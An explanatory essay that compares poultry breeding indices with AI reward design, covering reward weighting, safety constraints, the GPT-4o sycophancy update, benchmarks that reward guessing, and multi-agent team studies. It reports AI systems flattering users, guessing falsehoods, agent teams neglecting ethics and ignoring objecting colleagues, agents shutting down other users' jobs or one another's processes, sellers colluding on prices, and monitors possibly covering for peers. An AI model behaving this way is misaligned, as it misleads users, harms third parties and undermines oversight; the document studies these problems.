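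Selecting directly for a desirable trait usually improves it. Selection against feather pecking, for example, reduced the behaviour within three generations. This supports Christiano's cautious hope for AI systems, but only as long as good behaviour under test remains good evidence of behaviour elsewhere. The partial recovery in broilers' leg health is less reassuring, because breeders had decades to work on a fault that trained staff could see.

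## Weights, limits and measurement in AI reward design, 2018–2026

An AI developer who finds that training is eroding something valuable can, much as a poultry breeder can, give the neglected objective more weight in the score, limit how far it may fall, or measure it better. Researchers have worked out the first two options in some detail. Two well-documented failures, a chatbot that flattered its users and tests that reward guessing, resulted largely from poor measurement.

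### Weighted sums of rewards

In the weighted sum that developers usually train on, each reward r has a weight w:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

This total has the same form as a selection index. A common way to train on it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The system writes several answers to one question, and the training program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the system to make the above-average answers more likely. Breeders also divide by the standard deviation to turn a selection differential into a selection intensity.

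As with leg soundness in the invented flock, giving an objective a positive weight does not guarantee that it improves. In a system with only two parameters, a small increase in the first might change helpfulness by 4 units and honesty by −1, while the same increase in the second changes helpfulness by −1 and honesty by 1. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of w, the formula for a small training step gives a change of 17 − 5w in helpfulness and 2w − 5 in honesty, in multiples of the step size.

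| Weight on honesty | Change in helpfulness | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +17 | −5 |
| 1 | +12 | −3 |
| 2.5 | +4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 |

Honesty still declines when it has the same weight as helpfulness, because helpfulness responds more strongly to the parameters and so determines most of the parameter update. Similarly, the more heritable trait determines most of a breeder's ranking.

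In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on maths problems. They gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer and a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length reward was easier to earn, and the length score quickly became almost perfect, while correctness dropped at first. The table shows the results on problems from AIME, a hard American school competition.

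| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO on the sum of both rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, which standardizes each reward first | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, with length credit only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

In the second row, accuracy fell by five points even though correctness and length had equal weight. It rose slightly on four other sets of problems and fell only on the set where the untrained model had most often exceeded the limit.

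Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, which clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximize the easier reward first, almost regardless of the weights. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and the weights then had more predictable effects.

A weight can also cancel out in GRPO. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong and two are short. Their rewards then differ only in the length term, and GRPO removes that term's weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards. The short answers get the same advantage whether the weight is 1 or 0.25.

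*BalCapRL* (2026) shows that GRPO also loses information by treating any two answers with the same weighted sum alike, so a correct, overlong answer can count the same as a wrong, short one. A selection index can keep a bird with bad legs for the same reason. GDPO avoids some of this loss by standardizing each reward separately before adding them. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, this raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%, averaged over five runs.

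*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes how GRPO handles correlated rewards. When rewards rise and fall together, their sum varies more, so dividing by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes training updates smaller. The reward with the largest numerical scale dominates this effect. Hu and colleagues correct for scale by using correlations in the divisor. They trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards, and average pass rates on four benchmarks were 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

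The method changes how strongly training responds to each question but not how the answers rank, whereas a breeder uses correlations to set the coefficients themselves. It also does not guarantee progress on every reward. In the second-smallest model, the share of correct programs that ran faster than a reference solution fell from 59% before training to 47% after, although speed had a positive weight. This is weak evidence of harm, because the two percentages are based on only about 7 and 20 correct programs.

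Other researchers change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) describes runs in which one reward stopped changing early while another was still moving, and it adjusts the weights by stage. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight toward rewards that the model has not yet mastered. Breeders also update their weights, but because the value of a trait has changed. A developer who moves weight away from a mastered objective should keep measuring it, since optimizing the rest of the score may now make performance on that objective worse.

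### Limits and Lagrange multipliers

A developer who can't say how much weight to give honesty or safety may still be able to say how much harm is acceptable. Constrained training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average of another measure, such as harmfulness, at or below a set limit. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor applied this idea to simulated robots in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018).

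Chatbot developers later adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. In 2023 Dai and colleagues combined the two ideas as Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains that Safe RLHF uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm.

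The program enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. It trains on r − λc and adjusts λ as it goes:

new λ = λ + α × (average cost − d), but never below zero

Suppose the limit is 2% harmful answers and α is 10. If 5% of the answers in a batch are harmful, λ rises by 0.3, and the penalty for harm increases in the next batch. If the rate then falls to 1%, λ drops by 0.1.

At any moment, the program is training on a weighted sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the total for several objectives as Σ wₖRₖ + Σ λⱼRⱼ, where the multipliers λⱼ act exactly as the weights wₖ do. The restricted index works the same way, with λ added to the economic weight of the protected trait. In the two-parameter example, a developer who gives honesty no weight but forbids it to fall gets a multiplier of 2.5, while one who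 starts with a weight of 1 gets a multiplier of 1.5. Both take the same training step, because the total weight on honesty is 2.5 in each case.

A limit therefore implies a weight, λ, which developers can read when training ends. If λ settles at 40 in the chatbot example, preventing one harmful answer in every hundred is worth 0.4 points of average reward. A developer who finds that figure far too high or low has a reason to reconsider the limit.

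The main difference from breeding is the method of finding λ. A breeder calculates it in advance from estimated genetic correlations, and if the estimates are wrong, the protected trait drifts. The training program finds it by trial and error, so it can correct for a correlation that nobody estimated. However, the program adjusts λ only in response to the kinds of harm that the harm model recognizes.

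A fixed penalty is simpler, but it may be too weak. *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of robot control, argues that a fixed penalty can still favour high-reward behaviour that exceeds the safety budget. Constrained methods can have the same problem if they cap the multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its method on a very small language model, keeps the multiplier between zero and a chosen maximum. If enforcing the limit requires a larger multiplier, the capped multiplier acts as a fixed weight and training can break the limit.

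*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the multiplier method guarantees the limit for the average of the versions produced during training, while a company releases a single version. For a large model, averaging the versions' parameters does not produce a model that behaves like that average. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. By the logic of the two-parameter example, this penalty must be at least as large as the multiplier would have been, since a penalty of 1 would not protect honesty there if honesty had no other weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* instead changes how the multiplier and the model are updated, and aims to make the final version itself converge.

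All these limits apply to averages, so a chatbot can meet one while still giving a few terrible answers among many harmless ones. Similarly, a restricted index can hold average soundness steady while some birds can barely walk.

### Which compromises a weighted sum can reach

Weighted sums would be a poor tool if no choice of weights led to some of the best compromises. Breeders who use a linear index don't have this problem. At a fixed selection intensity i, the responses that different indices can produce form an ellipsoid, or with two traits an ellipse:

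d′G⁻¹PG⁻¹d = i²

Here d is the list of changes in the traits, and P and G are the tables used to derive the index. All the responses in the table for the invented flock lie on this ellipse. Because its edge curves everywhere, each point on the edge is the single best response for one set of relative weights. By changing the weights gradually, a breeder can move smoothly from the fastest gain in body weight to the fastest gain in soundness. Choosing half the parents on one index and half on another would give a response inside the ellipse, which is worse than the response from a single intermediate index.

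In AI, the equivalent is the set of average scores that different policies (rules for choosing answers) can achieve. If a developer flips a coin before each conversation to choose between policy A and policy B, the average scores are halfway between the two policies' scores. If such randomizing is allowed, the set is convex, meaning it has no dents. Every efficient compromise, in which no score can rise without another falling, then maximizes some weighted sum of the scores.

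The edge of a convex set can have straight stretches, though, and a weighted sum cannot single out a compromise on them. Suppose a request has two possible answers, one with a helpfulness of 3 and a harm of 2, the other with a helpfulness of 2 and no harm. If the score is helpfulness minus λ times harm, the first answer always wins when λ is below 0.5 and the second always wins when it is above, so average harm jumps from 2 to 0. A developer who wants average harm of 1 needs the model to give each answer half the time, but at λ = 0.5 every mixture of the two scores the same. Maximizing helpfulness with average harm limited to 1 selects the even mixture.

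RLHF usually makes the jump more gradual, because developers also penalize the system for moving away from the original model. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its original probability times exp((r − λc)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where β is the strength of that penalty. If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 1, the riskier answer appears 73% of the time at λ = 0, 50% at 0.5 and 27% at 1. Average harm falls from 1.46 to 1.00 to 0.54. Because the penalty rounds off the straight edge, changing the weight shifts the outcome gradually, much as it does for a breeder.

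This reasoning fails if people care about more than averages. Suppose one chatbot scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third chatbot's weighted sum is always 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5, so no weighted sum selects the third. A coin flip between the first two averages 5 on both qualities, which looks better than the third, but every user then gets a chatbot that is either useless or unsafe. Anyone who needs both qualities at once is better off with the third.

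It also assumes that training finds the best policy for each set of weights. Real training adjusts one network a little at a time and may stop far from the best policy. Liu and colleagues changed the weight on length with little effect, probably because of the training process rather than the shape of the attainable set.

### Whether a single reward is enough

Researchers have also argued about whether one number can express everything an AI system should aim for. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing a reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. They wrote, as quoted in the reply *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", along with trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They saw methods that keep objectives separate as solutions to special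 cases.

According to the reply, separate objectives are the more general approach, because a single reward is the special case with one objective. A system that has learned about each objective separately can also adapt faster when people's priorities change.

Defenders of single rewards can answer the three-chatbot example by pointing out that a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the reward for each answer is the lower of its helpfulness and safety scores, the third chatbot wins by 4 to 0. This works only because the designer measured helpfulness and safety separately and knew how to combine them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) later examined which goals a single reward can express at all.

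Breeders have a practical answer to part of this dispute. They estimate each trait separately, then apply the weights to get the single ranking they need. This lets them see when one trait declines while the total improves, and change the weights without estimating the traits again. AI developers could keep separate scores for the same reasons, even if they train on a combined score.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

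On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

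Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.5 points for a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.2. Flattery still loses 0.3 points with any one change, but it gains 0.1 with all three, so training starts to increase it. The actual numbers are unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal.

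OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so in breeders' terms avoiding it was part of the goal, but it was barely in the criterion. The primary signal happened to penalize sycophancy, and diluting that signal removed this indirect protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

Standard evaluations before launch looked good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used, so it was poorly suited to finding the reward's faults. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

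Length of use probably mattered too. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them, and a thumbs-up records only the first reaction. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views are compatible with using complaints to find faults while giving praise little weight.

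OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. A broiler company would have needed years to replace the affected stock. The quick reversal helped because users could easily see the fault and complain about it. A decline in a quality that users can't easily judge might have lasted much longer.

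The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let faults in behaviour block a launch even when the main figures look good. The last promise amounts to a minimum standard in addition to the score, like Aviagen's rule that excludes any bird with a leg defect.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A more common scoring fault encourages AI systems to state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then earns 0.01 points on average, so a system that always guesses will, on average, outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know.

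Developers use these tests to compare versions of their models, so the tests serve as a selection criterion even when nobody trains on them directly. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few separate tests for false statements will help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the system the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3.

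Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that works this way, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and none for declining to answer. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that got 90% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers were wrong.

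The rates vary enormously. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts them at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. For three of these models, the published figures are enough to work out what happened to every hundred questions:

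| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Opus 5.5 ranks first if the penalty is less than about 0.6 times the reward for a right answer. Carbon ranks first between about 0.6 and about 4 times the reward, and Argon ranks first above that. Someone playing a quiz and someone checking a medicine dose should therefore rank the same models differently, just as two farmers may rightly disagree about the weights in an index. A test that counts only right answers sets the penalty to zero regardless of how the model will be used.

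The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared, and that the best scored 13 on a scale from −100 to 100. Carbon scored 54 in October 2026. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, and newer models know more, so the rise doesn't prove that penalizing guesses reduced guessing. The high rates of guessing in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that many developers still give little weight to discouraging guesses.

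Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests into one index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the knowledge test 10% of the weight and a low hallucination rate 5%. On those two components together, Opus 5.5 would earn fewer points than Argon, although Opus answers about a third more questions correctly.

### Breeding practices that AI developers could test

Breeders estimate the correlations between traits before they choose an index, whereas AI developers more often choose weights first and then observe the results. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for information, is a partial exception. Each run receives a score from 0 to 1 for its final answer, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding sources. The researchers first tested several possible weights for the bonus on 3,840 saved runs to see how often each would reverse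 the ranking of two runs. With the weight they chose, a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, but the bonus can reverse closer comparisons. For example, an answer worth 0.5 with full progress beats one worth 0.7 with none.

Such a check covers only how scores vary together among existing answers, which corresponds to the phenotypic correlation. A breeder also needs the genetic correlation, which can be quite different, as in the invented flock. The counterpart in AI is how training on one reward changes all the other scores. A developer could estimate this by doing several short training runs from the same starting point, each on a single reward, and measuring every objective after each run. Neither *Beyond Outcome Rewards* nor the correlation method of Hu and colleagues does this. The first open question is how long such estimates stay useful.

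Testing in harsher environments is more familiar. OpenAI uses red teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its faults, but at the time of the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. Sycophancy harms ordinary users, perhaps most in long conversations with people who are upset. Poultry breeders run harsh tests and also measure how well results at the clean site predict results on farms. A developer could similarly rank twenty saved versions of a model on short, ordinary questions and again on long, difficult conversations, then see how well the rankings agree. It is not known how much agreement would be enough for AI.

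Minimum standards have spread further in testing than in training. In Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, an agent gets zero for an office task if it breaks a guardrail, and a program gets zero if it fails a blocking check. A legal task scores zero if the answer contains a material falsehood. The rule that gave length credit only to correct answers applied a similar standard in training and improved on a plain weighted sum, but it covered only two objectives, both of which a computer can check.

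With many objectives, strict minimum standards may leave too little to select from, as they do in breeding. In GRPO, if every answer to a question fails some standard and scores zero, every score equals the group average and the system learns nothing from that question. Developers could start with loose standards and tighten them as the system improves, as Aviagen's staff did when they began to count milder leg defects. To test whether this protects a neglected objective better than a multiplier does, researchers could train copies of the same model under each rule and compare their worst answers as well as their average scores.

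## Rewarding one agent or the whole group

Developers increasingly run teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as files and messages. The Purdue hen experiments suggest that developers should test agents in the groups where they will work, and perhaps reward the group's result instead of each agent's own. Experiments with AI agents support the advice on testing much more strongly than the advice on rewards.

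### Credit in a team

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a team's result. Suppose nine agents share a computer and score points for the jobs they finish. The table shows how one agent's habit affects the points.

| Agent's habit | Own points | Change for each of the other eight | Change in the team's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogs the computer | 10 | −2 | −6 |
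| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares useful tools | 4 | +1 | +12 |

Rewarding each agent for its own points trains it to hog the computer, which harms the team more than the other habits do. Griffing's model describes the same problem in a hen that does well at her cage-mates' expense.

Rewarding individuals sometimes helps the group as well. Ellen and colleagues report that mink that bite more are also bitten more, so a breeder who picks animals with few bite marks should also reduce biting.

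If the developer instead rewards every agent with the team's total, the reward ranks the three habits correctly, but agents learn slowly. Suppose the points of each of the other eight agents vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 28, much larger than the 6 points by which hogging lowers the total. An agent would need about 90 runs to reduce the error in its average to 3 points. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a shared reward as often a poor choice for this reason.

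A shared reward also gives an idle agent as much as a busy one. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) warns that lazy agents then have no reason to improve. An idle agent could still raise its reward by working, but its effort changes the total so little that training may not detect the difference. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem in teams of language models too.

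### Difference rewards

One solution is to reward each agent with the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent:

difference reward = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G is the team's score, z is what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ is z without agent i's part. In the example, an agent earns −6 for hogging, 0 for idleness and 12 for sharing tools. The other agents' luck appears in both terms and cancels out. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives two aims for this design. An agent's reward should agree with the team's score, and other agents should affect that reward as little as possible. An early version was called "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as if he had never been born. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) likewise compares the world with one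 in which the agent "had never existed".

The difference reward is the counterpart of a hen's total breeding value, which includes both her effect on her own output and her effects on the other hens in her group. If effects are additive and the agent is replaced by an idle one, the difference reward equals the agent's own output plus its effect on each of the other agents.

A breeder cannot rerun a cage's year without one hen, so has to estimate social effects statistically from many cages. A developer can sometimes rerun the task with one agent replaced, but *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that the developer can reset, and that it can be hard to choose what the replacement agent should do. Otherwise, researchers can train a model to estimate the score the rerun would have given, but errors in the estimates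 can remove much of the gain, as they may have done in the quail experiments.

Difference rewards also undervalue backups. Suppose a team earns 10 points if any agent finds a dangerous bug, and two agents find it. Removing either agent wouldn't change the team's score, so both earn zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. The first of the two to join adds 10 points and the other adds none, so each averages 5. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines Shapley-based credit with rewards for overall accuracy and tool use in language-model teams with a planner and workers. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists only four multi-agent methods among 56.

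### Evolving motives by group results

An experiment at DeepMind came close to repeating selection by cage in software. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, drew groups of five players from a population of 50 learning agents to play two games. In Cleanup, players earned a point for each apple they picked, but apples stopped growing unless someone left the orchard to clean the water supply, and cleaning earned no points. In Harvest, apples grew back only near apples that players had left unpicked.

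Each agent learned from its own points plus an inner reward, which a small neural network calculated from how well all five players had recently done. Evolution slowly changed these inner rewards while the agents learned to play.

Without inner rewards, groups scored a total of about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. When the researchers selected each agent's inner reward based on that agent's own points and grouped players at random, Cleanup did not improve and Harvest improved only moderately. When they instead gave all five players the same inner reward and selected it based on the group's total, scores in both games rose to about the level a hand-designed rule had reached. Matching cooperative agents with one another worked about as well, as long as the agents had inner rewards.

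Both successful methods grouped similar individuals together. Five players with the same inner reward are equivalent to perfect relatives with respect to that reward, so the experiment supports housing relatives together as much as it supports group selection. The agents also had exact information about one another's rewards, which real agents rarely have.

### Safe alone, less safe in a team

Developers usually train and test language models one at a time, much as egg breeders tested hens alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 met business goals better than a single agent but followed Anthropic's published principles less well. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher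 on ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, or 2.27 points higher excluding refusals. Agents with narrow jobs often ignored the ethical problem, and some stopped emailing colleagues who objected. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in consulting and in one software task but persisted in the other. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by comparing one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. Each built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the 100 test patients. Of these, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, and treating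 those 27 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows how much worse teams scored than single agents on safety, in percentage points. In the second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
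| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from team tests on a different task. Hen families likewise ranked differently in single cages than in nine-hen cages.

Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice missed patients, or try to fix the fault. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This is good evidence but not proof, partly because the AI judge that labelled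 the behaviours knew how each run had turned out. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the teams' sepsis score by 26 points. A written safety specification raised it by 15, and doing both raised it by 32. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

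The safety score counts only the sepsis cases that the program caught. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. Some low-scoring teams may therefore have been following the cost instruction. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the single agent's compromise as the standard.

### One agent for each user

Agents in a team may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested two setups in 77 scenarios where users shared a limited resource. Either one agent served everyone, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

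| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for releasing code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

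Much of the damage came from inaction and poor communication, unlike in the hens' cages. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In group bookings, agents almost always sent the special request, but the agent placing the order had often not received it yet. The researchers found repairs that didn't change any rewards. When they reran failed Opus 5 bookings and blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply tried again. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent.

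OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so rewarding the group's total could encourage takeovers. A hen that injures a cage-mate lowers the cage's egg count, but an agent that stops another user's minor job may raise the team's score, which makes that user's interests a neglected objective.

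### Conditions for group reward to work

None of these studies of language-model teams retrained the agents on individual and group rewards to compare the results. The case for group reward therefore relies on the results in hens, which depended on a harsh test and on housing related hens together.

Testing AI agents while permissions stop them from accessing one another's files is like testing hens with trimmed beaks, because developers can't tell from the team's score what the agents would do without those restrictions. Developers can remove the restrictions inside an isolated copy of the system. They should also vary the size of the team, since agents that take part in a group of four may do nothing in a group of sixteen.

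Selecting whole cages works better when the hens in each cage are related, because a cage's score is a poor measure of any one hen if her cage-mates are unrelated to her. But relatives are not always essential. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment in which selecting randomly formed groups of flour beetles changed population size, although selecting individuals did not. AI developers can also use difference rewards to get a clear signal of each agent's contribution, but only if they can work out how the team would have done without that agent.

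### Copies of one model as relatives

Copies of one model look like clones, which have a relatedness of 1. In Griffing's model, individual selection among clones always moves the trait in the intended direction. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* also cites Hamilton's rule, under which helping can evolve if rb > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to others and c the cost to the helper. Among clones, this condition reduces to b > c.

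Whether this applies to AI depends on how developers use the scores. Suppose two copies of a model play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and its victim 0. A developer who tests two versions of the model, each against its own copy, sees 3 points for the cooperative version and 1 for the cheating one, and keeps the cooperative one. Ordinary gradient training on each copy's own points instead strengthens whichever move earns more against the other player's current behaviour. That move is always cheating, which earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it cheats, so both copies learn to cheat even though they share every parameter. Rewarding each copy with the pair's total makes cooperating the better move, because it then earns 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates and 5 instead of 2 if it cheats.

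Copies of a model can also come into conflict after training. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of a model that were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to kill one another's processes. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Shared parameters did not prevent conflict when the instructions clashed, so copies with different users may behave less like sisters than their relatedness suggests.

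Being alike also causes problems when agents need to divide up work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

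### Cooperation against outsiders

Agents that cooperate well may do so at other people's expense. Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched prices to the penny without one by watching a public list. Rewarding the sellers for their total profit would strengthen this behaviour, because that total doesn't include customers' losses. Selection by cage similarly failed to count some harms, as the aggressive males of the Purdue line showed.

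The same concern applies when copies of a model monitor one another, since they may miss the same faults or cover for each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop a swarm of agents that carried out an attack. That is weak evidence of loyalty to one another, because the agents may not have seen reporting as their job. Developers could learn more by adding a few agents from other companies, simulated customers and human supervisors to a team and recording how the team treats them.
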